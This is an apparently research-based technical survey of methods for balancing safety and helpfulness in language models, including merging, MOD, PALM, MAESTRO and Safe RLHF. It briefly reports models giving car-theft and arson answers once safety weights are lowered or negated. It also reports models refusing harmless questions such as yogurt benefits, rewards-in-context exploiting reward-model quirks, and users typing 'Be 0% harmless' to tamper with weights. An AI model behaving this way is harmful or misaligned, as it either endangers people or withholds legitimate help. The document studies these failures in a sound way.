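Plain averaging went wrong in the example because it ignored how steeply each reward falls. Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning*, correct for this with Bayesian statistics. They treat each expert as the centre of a probability distribution over good parameters, which is narrow in directions where performance falls off quickly. They raise each expert's distribution to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and take the peak as the merged model. If every distribution is normal and equally wide in all directions, the peak is the plain average. If the widths differ, each parameter of the merged model becomes

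θ_w = (w·H_s·θ_s + (1 − w)·H_h·θ_h) / (w·H_s + (1 − w)·H_h),

where H_s and H_h measure the steepness around each expert. For y in the example, the steepnesses are 1 and 4, so the formula gives (0.5 − 2) / 2.5 = −0.6, the exact answer. It is exact only because both rewards are quadratic. For a real network, Monzón Maldonado and colleagues have to estimate the steepness, usually for each parameter separately, and the error tends to be largest when the objectives have similar weights.

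A developer can use merged models as previews. The developer scores many quick merges, picks a few promising weights, and then runs joint training at those weights. In one experiment, which adapted a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to translate from German and French, joint training at one weighting took about 17 hours. Training separately for each language took 8 to 9 hours, after which a merge took one minute.

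A more elaborate version represents each expert as a mixture of normal distributions, built from repeated runs or saved checkpoints. On three sentiment tasks, the best preview scored 94.1% with mixtures and 93.5% with plain averaging. But the better previews led to only slightly better weights. When Monzón Maldonado and colleagues trained at the five weights that scored best in each kind of preview, the top score was 95.4% with mixtures and 95.2% with plain averaging, while the best weight overall gave 95.5%. For translation, plain averaging led to a weight as good as any they tried. A developer who only wants a shortlist may not need the extra work of building mixtures.

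They also argue that more flexible distributions can never make the merge worse. Their proof shows that one merge is closer to the ideal than another exactly when its approximations to the separate losses are closer on average. It does not show that more flexible distributions always give closer approximations. In one image experiment, the more flexible mixtures scored 88.1%, while single normal distributions scored 88.3%.

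Other researchers score a few merged models and fit a curve to predict the scores at untried weights. *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space* (2026) continues the probabilistic approach by repeating an update until the merged parameters converge. The previews by Monzón Maldonado and colleagues covered image recognition, sentiment and translation, where one model can often do every task well. Safety and helpfulness conflict more sharply on borderline prompts, so previews could be less reliable there.

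### Mixing next-token probabilities

Experts can also stay separate, with their predictions combined while they write. Shi and colleagues call this multi-objective decoding (MOD). It follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the safety expert is π_s and the helpfulness expert is π_h, then

π_s(y|x)^w · π_h(y|x)^(1−w) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( [w·s + (1 − w)·h] / β ).

The right-hand side is the best policy for weight w, so multiplying the experts' probabilities recovers it without any further training.

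The household-cleaner prompt shows how multiplying the experts' probabilities differs from averaging them. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the safety expert refuses 88% of the time and gives the limited answer (B) 12% of the time. The helpfulness expert gives the full answer 98% of the time and B only 2%. Averaging these probabilities would give B 7% of the time. Multiplying them at w = 0.5 and rescaling gives B 63% of the time, the same as in the earlier table for direct training. B's share is this high because each of the other answers is very unlikely under at least one expert.

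The result is exact for whole responses, but there are too many possible responses to list. MOD therefore applies the rule one token at a time, picking the token with the highest combined score. This can produce an opening that both experts score highly but would continue in incompatible ways. The derivation also assumes that each expert is optimal and that all share a reference model and a KL penalty. If the safety expert's penalty were twice as large, safety would have half the intended influence. Shi and colleagues prove that small errors in the experts cause only a limited loss, as long as no expert has moved far from the reference model.

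Parameter merging provably has no such guarantee, because under a KL penalty there are cases where no weighted average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy. In safety experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, MOD generally had a better front than parameter merging and a slightly worse one than separate runs. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its total reward was 12.8% higher than merging's. However, MOD has to run every expert for every token, whereas a merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. MOD's experts can differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens.

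### Choosing which weights to cover

All these methods can produce a model for any weight, which leaves the developer with more candidates than anyone can inspect. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, look for a small set that serves every weight nearly as well as a model made for it. Let J_w(π) be a policy's average combined reward at weight w minus the KL penalty, and let opt(w) be the highest value that any policy can reach. A set of policies is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every w, at least one member satisfies

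J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε)·opt(w) − δ.

Here ε allows a percentage loss and δ allows a fixed one. When ε is zero, δ limits regret, so a portfolio extends the earlier regret rule from one policy to several. On the cleaner prompt without a KL penalty, B alone has a maximum regret of 0.4. A and C together have a maximum regret of 0.13, which occurs at the weight where they tie. Keeping all three reduces the maximum regret to zero.

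The algorithm, PALM, starts with a grid of weights. Raising an objective's weight from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles its influence, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 adds a tenth, so PALM spaces small weights by ratio. With a step of μ = 0.4 and a cut-off of α = 0.2, it uses the values 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. There are no values between zero and the cut-off because spacing by ratio all the way to zero would take infinitely many points. PALM gives one objective a value of 1 and the others any value from the list, then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. For two objectives, this gives 13 safety weights, which are 0, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28, 0.35, 0.43, 0.5, 0.57, 0.65, 0.72, 0.78, 0.83 and 1.

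Training a model at every grid point would give a portfolio, but PALM first checks whether the existing models are good enough. This requires an upper limit on opt(w) at untested weights. For any fixed policy, J_w is a straight line in w, because the policy's average scores and its KL penalty don't depend on the weight. At each w, opt(w) is the value of the highest line. The maximum of a set of straight lines is convex, so between two tested weights, opt(w) cannot exceed the straight line joining its values at those weights.

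Suppose a developer has the best responses to the cleaner prompt at w = 0 and w = 1, which are C and A. Both score 1.0, so opt(0.5) can be at most 1.0. At w = 0.5, the better of these two responses scores only 0.60, so the gap could be as large as 0.40. The developer therefore trains a model at w = 0.5, which gives B and scores 0.70. Now opt(0.25) can be at most (1.0 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.85, and C already scores 0.80. At w = 0.75 the limit is also 0.85, and A scores 0.775. Repeating the calculation for every other weight shows that the best of the three models is never more than 0.09 below opt. The actual loss is zero, but the developer can establish the 0.09 limit without training another model.

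PALM repeats this step, each time training at the grid point with the largest possible shortfall, until every point is within the tolerance. It can also use two other limits, based on how large the rewards and the penalty can be. It then prunes the set of models by keeping the one that adequately covers the most grid points, adding the one that covers the most of the remaining points, and continuing until it has covered them all.

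Pruning can remove a model that the developer would have wanted to see. If a loss of 0.15 is acceptable, A and C together cover every weight on the cleaner prompt. On a coarse grid of 0, 0.5 and 1, A and C each cover two points and the limited answer covers only one, so PALM would discard the limited answer. On the 13-point grid above, the limited answer covers the most points, so PALM would keep it. A portfolio can have a small loss in the combined reward and still lack an important kind of behaviour.

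Kim and colleagues prove that, for d objectives, the portfolio never needs more than

d·(2 + (6/μ)·log(1/α))^(d−1)

models. The losses it allows are ε of at most 2μ and δ of at most 3dαR + 2μF, where R bounds the total size of the rewards and F bounds the penalty. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the limit is 556 models for two objectives and about 232,000 for three. It is so loose because it has to hold for any rewards at all.

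### How few models were enough

In experiments, PALM needed far fewer models than the bound allows. The table gives the largest portfolio for each of four tasks. The worst loss is the largest percentage by which the portfolio fell short of a policy made for the test weight. The last column gives the worst loss for the same number of policies at evenly spaced weights.

| Task | Grid points | Policies tried | Policies kept | Worst loss, PALM | Worst loss, even spacing |
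|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: brevity and helpfulness | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Safety and helpfulness | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 61 | 14 | 6 | 0.00% | 1.0% |
| Four scores, including safety | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

In the safety task, the 8 policies were settings of MOD with the same two experts, so PALM reduced the evaluation needed but not the training. Kim and colleagues measured each setting on 200 prompts and tested the portfolio at 100 random weights. A single setting lost up to 44%, two lost up to 5.4%, and three lost up to 1.6%. Two evenly spaced settings, w = 0 and w = 1, did as well as PALM's two, losing up to 5.3%. By this measure, a developer who had both extremes gained little from adding intermediate settings.

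The comparison with even spacing gives PALM an advantage because PALM tried 8 settings and kept the best 4, while the evenly spaced portfolio started with only 4. Kim and colleagues also ran PALM's search and pruning on an evenly spaced grid. In the safety task, the resulting portfolios of 3 and 4 settings were practically as good as PALM's. Most of the benefit in that task came from measuring policies before choosing among them, and little came from PALM's grid.

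The search reduces training the most on the fourth task, because a grid over four objectives has thousands of points and the search trained models at no more than 12 of them. Kim and colleagues picked these four scores from 19 because the four overlapped little. When they tested the same portfolios with weights spread over all 19 scores, the losses grew only moderately.

If a training run ends badly, its value is too low, and so is the limit that PALM derives from it for nearby weights. PALM may then skip a necessary run. Kim and colleagues prove that such errors add to the total loss without compounding. Training noise can also reduce the number of runs that PALM saves. In the mathematics task with zero tolerance, PALM trained models at 6 to 13 of the 13 grid points, depending on the random seed.

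### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

Kim and colleagues give example answers to one question from the safety task, whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. They write the weights as pairs, apparently with helpfulness first. At (1, 0), the model answered that it depends on your perspective. At (0.70, 0.30), it answered that people generally consider it wrong, cruel and inhumane. At (0.5, 0.5), it answered that killing them for fun is not wrong, but that one should consider the animal's welfare. This answer also contained a garbled word and stray text. At (0, 1), the model gave almost the same answer without those errors.

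A portfolio of three evenly spaced weights would contain the last answer twice and miss the one that calls the killing wrong, which PALM's portfolio includes. On this prompt, a developer unsure whether w should be 0.5 or 1 would get the same answer either way, but changing w from 0.3 to 0.5 reverses the answer. Much of the uncertainty about w may be harmless in this way, but developers can only find out which part by examining the models' behaviour.

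The answers also don't become steadily more cautious as w rises. With all the weight on safety, the model approved of killing rabbits for fun, which few people would consider the safest reply. A developer therefore can't safely guess the behaviour at one weight from the behaviour at nearby weights. The researchers chose this single prompt to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

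### Prompts on which the models disagree

The same comparison can show which prompts the weight matters for. The developer gives every model in the set the same prompts and looks for answers that differ in substance. Models at w = 0.3 and w = 0.6 should both give a good soup recipe, but for the household cleaners, the first gives the full answer and the second gives the limited one. People then need to review only the prompts where the answers differ, and their verdicts also help estimate w.

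None of these papers tests this use of a portfolio. The models should come from weights that the developer considers plausible, because an expert trained on safety alone isn't rewarded for writing a good recipe, and comparing the two extremes would flag even the soup recipe. Two runs at the same weight will also differ somewhat, which gives a baseline for how much disagreement to ignore. Agreement may reflect a shared mistake, as with ensembles of reward models.

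### Who makes the choice

A portfolio assigns no probabilities to weights. PALM will keep a model for w = 0.02 if no other model performs well at that weight, even if nobody would ever choose that weight. If three of the four models have low weights, that doesn't make low weights more likely to be right. A developer who has a distribution over w can use it to drop implausible weights, but the portfolio doesn't provide that distribution. For the safety task, Kim and colleagues rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 across a separate group of policies, and a different scale could have led to a different portfolio.

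Someone still has to choose a model, and Rame and colleagues suggest that users could do so within limits set by models trained on diverse, carefully inspected rewards. Without limits, users could combine the experts into models that no developer would offer. Shi and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 5 and safety a weight of −4, then asked the combined model for the best accelerant for setting one's parents' house on fire, and it gave an enthusiastic answer. A developer can prevent this by offering users a few fixed settings and keeping the experts and their weights private.

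## One model that takes the weight as an input

A portfolio requires the developer to train, store and choose among several models. A conditioned policy, written π(y|x, w), replaces these with a single model that takes the weight w as an input along with the prompt x, so the developer can change the trade-off by changing w.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a weight w from a distribution, gives it to the model with a prompt, and scores the response by its combined reward at that w. On the household-cleaner prompt, the full answer (C) gets the highest reward when w is 0.2 and the refusal (A) gets the highest when w is 0.8, so the model can do well in both cases only by using the weight.

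Expected reward depends only on the mean weight, so a model that ignores the weight it is given behaves as if the developer had trained it at the average of the draws. With uniform draws, it would favour the limited answer (B) at every setting. Researchers call this kind of failure "mode collapse", and they call a model "steerable" if its behaviour varies widely as the weight changes.

### Ways to supply the weight

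The simplest way to give a model the weight is to write it into the prompt. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) begin each prompt with one weight for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses, uses the weights to compute a combined reward for each, and applies DPO to make the higher-scoring one more probable. One test prompt asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. At a harmlessness weight of 0.2, the model advised against it and listed the risks, and at 0.8 it refused. A model given weights in the same way but trained with ordinary reinforcement learning suggested a fake CV at 0.2.

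*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. The method scores every response in a dataset, writes the scores into the response's prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response, so the model learns what a response with given scores looks like. A formula then turns weights into targets. With two objectives, the target for any objective weighted at least 0.5 is the highest score in the data. An objective with a weight of 0.2 gets a target 40% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. At equal weights, both targets are the maximum, and for a borderline prompt there may be no response that reaches both. The method takes little compute because it needs no reinforcement learning. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for separate runs at five weights.

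The weight can also enter inside the network. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the model's parameter matrices and learns a small correction to it. For safety and helpfulness, their correction is

shared part + c·w·(safety part) + c·(1 − w)·(helpfulness part),

where training sets all three parts and the scaling factor c. Every layer has its own c, and fixing it in advance made the results much worse. Panacea's front for helpfulness and harmlessness was better than that of 11 separately trained models, another sign that separate runs can miss the best policy.

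*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) keeps one copy of some or all parameters per objective and averages the copies in proportion to the weights. *Rewarded soups* does this too, but only after training each expert alone, whereas *Conditional Language Policy* trains the copies together at many weights. Wang and colleagues show why that can matter with an example in which three responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on two objectives. Without a KL penalty, each expert always gives the response that scores highest on its own objective. Mixing the experts' probabilities therefore never produces the third response, which is the best at equal weights, but training on intermediate weights does. Copying only the attention layers (the parts that relate words to one another) worked nearly as well as copying everything, with a fifth of the extra memory.

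In their summarisation experiments, conditioning inside the network made the model more steerable than prompting did. The prompted model needed about 60,000 training steps to become steerable, while the averaged one needed 10,000. The prompted model gave almost the same results at every weight with 60 million parameters, but covered a much wider range with 770 million. Gupta and colleagues got a well-spread front using prompts with two of Google's PaLM 2 models, but a later attempt to reproduce MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B collapsed. The success of prompting seems to depend on how well the starting model follows such instructions, so it should work better as models improve.

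*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts these mechanisms so that the input, instead of being a weight, controls the model's sensitivity to risk.

### Which weights to train on

In theory, the training weights don't have to be drawn from the developer's beliefs about the right w. Zhong and colleagues prove that if one model is flexible enough to reach the best possible result at every weight, maximising the average over the draws recovers practically the whole Pareto front. This holds for any distribution that gives every part of the range some probability, because a model that is best at each weight also has the highest average. A developer who is 95% sure that w should be 0.8 could therefore train on uniform draws and enter 0.8 afterwards.

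Models have limited capacity and training time, so the distribution of w in training determines the values of w at which they perform well. Most of these methods draw w from a Dirichlet distribution. For two objectives, Dirichlet(1, 1) is uniform and puts 60% of its draws between w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. Dirichlet(5, 5) puts 96% there, and Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) puts 41% there.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, compared these three on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Dirichlet (5, 5) gave the best trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst between humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Gupta and colleagues had also found that the better choice depended on the task. In their harmlessness experiment, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but not balance the two. In summarisation,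 drawing mostly central weights produced a model that wrote much the same kind of summary at every setting.

This may be because the model needs training at intermediate weights to learn intermediate answers, such as B, to risky questions. For summaries, central weights may all favor similar text, so the model learns one compromise without needing to use the weight. Whatever the cause, the best distribution of training weights depends on how the objectives interact. Someone who thought the right weight was probably near 0.5, and sampled training weights from that belief, would get good results on risky questions but poor results on summaries.

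Beliefs about the weight still matter. There is little point in training at w = 0.05 if nobody will ever use it. The distribution also determines how much errors at each weight count towards the average score. Suppose that 10% of the draws fall in a range where good behaviour is hard to learn, and that one model scores 0.1 higher than another on the easy 90% and 0.1 lower on the hard 10%. The first model's average is 0.08 higher. Anyone who maximises expected reward should therefore prefer it if the distribution expresses the developer's beliefs, but the comparison means little if the developer chose the distribution for convenience.

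### An adversary that chooses the distribution

MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, changes the distribution during training so that the model gets more practice where it does worst. Its objective is

max over θ, min over α of E[J_w(θ)], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and J_w(θ) is the average combined reward when the model receives w. The vector α has one entry per objective, and each entry must stay between 0.001 and 100. Raising both entries concentrates the draws, while raising only the safety entry moves them towards high w. In MAESTRO, the model knows the weight before it responds, whereas in worst-case decoding one response has to work for any weight the adversary picks.

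Training starts with both entries at 1, so the first draws are uniform. In each round, the algorithm draws eight weights and has the model answer one prompt at each weight. The weight goes into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective.

The algorithm then compares each response with the other seven. On each objective, it averages σ(r − r′) over the other responses, where r is this response's score and r′ is the other's. This is the average Bradley-Terry probability that the response would beat another one in the batch. The algorithm then takes a weighted sum of these averages, using the response's own weight, to get an overall score R between 0 and 1.

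Next comes the adversary's update. For each objective i, the algorithm averages

gᵢ = (R − b)·(log wᵢ − ψ(αᵢ) + ψ(α₁ + … + α_M))

over the eight responses, where b is their average score, M is the number of objectives and ψ is the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function). The second bracket measures how much more probable the drawn weight would become if αᵢ rose slightly. Each entry then changes to

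αᵢ·exp(−η·gᵢ),

where η is 0.1 for two objectives. Multiplying, instead of adding, keeps every entry positive.

For example, suppose a response at w = 0.9 scores 0.2 below average in the first round. The second bracket is 0.89 for safety and −1.30 for helpfulness. This response alone would raise the safety entry from 1 to 1.018 and lower the helpfulness entry from 1 to 0.974, making high safety weights slightly more common. If the poor response had come at w = 0.5, both entries would have risen to 1.006, making weights near 0.5 slightly more common.

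Finally, the algorithm draws weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and trains the model on them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This step uses the weighted sum of raw scores with a KL penalty. Only the adversary's update uses the comparisons within the batch.

The limit of 100 on each entry keeps the adversary from concentrating on a single weight. Without the limit, training would reward improvement only at the worst weight, and would change abruptly whenever a different weight became the worst.

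### Results and cost

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on three datasets: Anthropic's prompts, BeaverTails (whose prompts are mostly harmful) and Reddit posts to summarise. The table gives results for the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, tested at 11 weights and averaged over five runs. Hypervolume is the area the front covers. The next two columns give the average and lowest combined reward across the 11 weights.

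| Method | Hypervolume | Average reward | Lowest reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

Training a separate model at each of the 11 weights took 101.94 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's front was at least as good. MAESTRO saves GPU hours because it needs only one training run. Rewarded Soups needs two and the separate models need eleven, and each of those runs takes about 9.3 GPU hours.

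When asked which animals people can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some at w = 0. At w = 0.5 it added advice to check local laws and get a licence, and at w = 1 it refused to answer. Trained models could also follow weights for objectives they hadn't been trained on. For example, a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness could trade humour against helpfulness when the instruction changed. In such tests, the trained models covered four to five times the range of the original model with the same prompts.

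These results are weaker evidence about the adversary than about training one conditioned model with reinforcement learning. For harmlessness against helpfulness on Anthropic's prompts, drawing weights from a fixed Dirichlet (5, 5) distribution covered as wide a range as MAESTRO, though MAESTRO got a somewhat better trade-off within that range. The adversary helped much more with humour. The baselines may also have underperformed, since Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Panacea and left out the extrapolation step of Bone Soups. In summarisation, where the two scores hardly conflict, Bone Soups had a better lowest reward than MAESTRO.

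Every method was trained and tested with the same small reward models. When different reward models judged the outputs, MAESTRO stayed ahead but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of the reward models used in training. The check also exposed a fault in the harmlessness scores. On Anthropic's prompts, models given high harmlessness weights refused questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, while the other one penalised them. At a high safety weight such as w = 0.9, a conditioned model will behave sensibly only if the safety score rewards sensible behaviour.

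### Low reward and high regret

MAESTRO's adversary looks for weights at which the model scores badly, but a low score doesn't show that the model could do better. On the cleaner prompt, the best available reward is 1.0 at w = 0 and w = 1, but only 0.68 at w = 0.4. A model might respond perfectly except that it gives the limited answer (B) instead of refusing when w is above 0.71. It would earn 0.68 at w = 0.4, which is the maximum there, and 0.8 at w = 1, where it could earn 1.0. An adversary that seeks low reward would train the model at w = 0.4, where it has nothing left to learn, while one that seeks high regret would train it at w = 1.

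Lee and colleagues note that the combined reward is far higher at the two ends of the weight range than near the centre, and conclude that the adversary concentrates on real conflicts between the objectives. That may well be true, but a perfect model would show the same pattern, because the highest achievable combined reward is usually lower between the ends than at them.

The max-min objective, as written, doesn't require the model to use the weight. The earlier mixture of 80% B and 20% C ignores w but has the same worst-case score as a perfectly steerable model, 0.68. In practice, MAESTRO favours the steerable model because the adversary has to spread its draws across weights, and the steerable model scores higher at every weight except the worst-case one.

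The difference between low reward and high regret matters most when training is short and the best achievable reward varies a lot with the weight. It does no harm if the model can get close to the best result at every weight, and Lee and colleagues prove that such a model also comes close to solving the max-min problem. It does little harm if the weights with low rewards are also the ones the model needs to practise, which seems to be true for harmlessness against helpfulness, where central draws were the best fixed choice. For humour, central draws made the front collapse but MAESTRO didn't, either because its adversary stayed away from the centre or because the early uniform draws had already taught the model to use the weight.

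With raw scores, adding a constant to every safety score would make low values of w look worst, so the adversary would keep drawing them. Comparing responses within each batch cancels the constant and limits the influence of a score with a wide scale. Rescaling each reward by its known range gave similar fronts, so the main benefit of the comparisons is that they don't require knowing the range.

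But R compares a response with the model's other responses, whereas regret compares it with the best response for its weight. For a perfect model on the cleaner prompt, with uniform draws and plain ranks instead of smoothed ones, R would be about 0.74 at w = 0.1, 0.50 at w = 0.5 and 0.79 at w = 0.9, so the adversary would still move towards the centre. To maximise regret, the adversary would need the best reward at each weight, which takes the separate training runs that conditioning is meant to avoid. A few runs might be enough, since PALM's straight-line limits bound the best reward at weights between those used in the runs.

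### Who sets the weight

After training, someone still has to choose a weight. Zhong and colleagues give the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards and want more help. A company that runs a homework service could set a high w for all its users. A stranger who claims to be a chemist is harder to accommodate, because the model can't check the claim.

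If nobody enters a weight, the model needs a default. The earlier rules for choosing a single policy also apply to this choice, so a developer who maximises expected reward would use the mean of the plausible weights, while one who minimises the largest regret might choose another value. In *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024), users state target levels for the objectives they care about, and the method adds up the scores of the rest. If the user states no targets, the method weights every objective equally.

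Another option is to let a network choose the weight for each prompt, as *Preference Orchestrator* (Liu and colleagues) does. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains such a network alongside the language model, partly by pulling the chosen weights towards the relative scores of the model's own responses. With a temperature of 1, a refusal of the cleaner prompt gives a target safety weight of 0.71, and a full answer gives 0.31. A default learned this way would tend to favour what the model already does, and it would not take account of anyone's view of how much safety should count.

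Letting users lower the weight on safety is riskier than letting them choose the tone or length of responses. When asked about ways to steal a car, Panacea refused with all the weight on harmlessness, but with all the weight on helpfulness it gave instructions, followed by advice on keeping one's own car secure. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could ask for harmful target scores. They say that every conditional training method has this problem and that developers need additional checks and filters. Wang and colleagues also call for vetting and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) of models that can adapt to different weights.

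How the weight enters the model affects how easily users can tamper with it. If it is text in the prompt, a user can type "Be 0% harmless" in a message, so the developer has to train the model to ignore weights from users. If it is a number inside the network, the developer's software sets it and users can't change it by typing, though anyone who has the parameters still can. Gupta and colleagues also caution that weights guide a model's responses without guaranteeing them, so even if no one has tampered with a setting of 0.8, it may not produce the intended behaviour on a particular prompt.

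A developer could set a minimum training weight, such as w = 0.5, so that the model isn't trained to be helpful regardless of harm. In this case, the developer's beliefs do belong in the sampling distribution, because they determine which weights to exclude. But a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety. At w = 0.5, a response that is 0.3 less safe still scores higher if it is 0.4 more helpful, no matter how dangerous the request is.

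## Setting a safety limit instead of a weight

Since a minimum weight doesn't guarantee a minimum level of safety, some researchers set the level directly. They train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF*, published in 2024, brought this approach to training on human preferences.

### A limit on average cost

Safe RLHF trains a reward model R on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C on harmlessness comparisons, where a higher cost means a more harmful response. Crowdworkers also checked each response against 14 categories of harm. As in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, these labels set the zero point of the cost scale, with harmful responses above zero. In the first round, the cost model classified 95.6% of test responses correctly. A model trained on the comparisons alone classified 55.4% correctly, and no cut-off separated its costs for safe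 and harmful responses.

The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. To solve this, they add a penalty with an adjustable size λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of { E[R(x, y)] − λ·(E[C(x, y)] − τ) }.

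Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. After each step on the policy, the algorithm updates λ by the rule

log λ_new = log λ + α·λ·(average cost − τ),

where α is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. In the third round, for example, α was 0.04 and τ was −3. If λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, the limit is broken by 2 points and λ rises to 1.08.

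### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight model trained to follow instructions but with no safety training. In each round, they collected new labels, retrained both scoring models and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that had exposed its weaknesses. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model declined to answer but then discussed suitable weapons anyway. The third-round model refused properly and suggested where to find help.

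People judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. After the third round, the figure was 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons by people, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Alpaca was evidently well inside the Pareto front, so training could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness.

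The researchers also trained models on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or safety but made the other worse, and the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising because, in theory, some fixed value gives the same best policy as the limit. The researchers may not have tested that value, or training may be easier when λ is adjusted along the way. In either case, the result shows that Safe RLHF was better at finding a good policy, but it doesn't show that no fixed weight could produce the same policy.

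### The multiplier is an exchange rate

λ is the amount of helpfulness that training will give up to lower the cost by one unit. Safe RLHF divides its training signal by 1 + λ, so helpfulness counts for 1/(1 + λ) and safety for λ/(1 + λ). In the notation used so far,

w = λ / (1 + λ).

The division also keeps the KL penalty at β for every λ, so once λ settles, the ideal policy is exactly the best policy for that w.

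The household-cleaner prompt shows the correspondence, with the same three responses and scores as before. In the table, safety is the negative of cost, so the limit becomes a minimum for average safety. β is 0.1, and the three responses start with equal probabilities.

| Minimum average safety | Final λ | Equivalent w | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
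| 0.92 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.28 |

Setting a safety limit turns uncertainty about the weight into uncertainty about the limit. A developer who can't decide whether average safety should be at least 0.7 or at least 0.9 is in the same position as one who can't decide between w = 0.51 and w = 0.74. Safe RLHF changed its limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the next two.

The translation between λ and w works in both directions, so the developer can use it as a check. If the final λ implies w = 0.98 but overall preference labels suggest a w between 0.5 and 0.8, either the limit is too strict or the scores are on odd scales.

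The exchange rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the minimum average safety is 0.9, and half of the prompts are recipe requests, where every response has a safety score of 1. The responses to the prompt about cleaners then need to average only 0.8, and the equivalent w falls from 0.74 to 0.59. If nine in ten prompts are recipe requests, the model can give the full answer about cleaners every time and still average 0.92. The limit then has no effect, and λ falls towards zero. A fixed weight would give the same policy on the prompt about cleaners in all three cases.

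One clear advantage of a limit over a weight is that the developer needs a meaningful scale only for harm. Tripling every helpfulness score changes the trade-off that a fixed w produces, but it doesn't change which policy is most helpful within the limit, apart from the effect of the KL penalty.

Later methods adjust the same trade-off differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

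### A confidence bound on the cost

Training can only estimate the average cost from a sample of responses, so a model that seems to meet the limit may actually exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test. Its method, High-Confidence RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a general design for algorithms that must meet a requirement with a chosen probability.

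The method first splits the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on one set, then has the candidate answer the m prompts in the other set and calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

U = average cost + t·(standard deviation of the costs) / √m.

Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the chance of error that the developer accepts. For δ = 0.1 and a large m, it is about 1.28. If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the candidate. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is the intended test only when τ is zero.)

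Suppose τ is zero and a candidate's test costs average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With 4,000 test prompts, the bound is −0.5 + 0.20 = −0.30, so the candidate passes. The same candidate fails with 400 test prompts, because the bound rises to −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14.

The separate test set matters because training adjusts the model thousands of times to lower its cost on the training prompts, which makes its average there look better than it would on new ones. To give the candidate a good chance of passing, Chittepu and colleagues also make the limit stricter during training. The average cost plus K standard deviations must stay below τ, where

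K = 4t/√B + 2t/√m

and B is the number of responses in a training batch. With a batch of 128 and the same standard deviation of 10, training aims for an average about 5 points below the limit, while the final test requires a margin of only 0.2.

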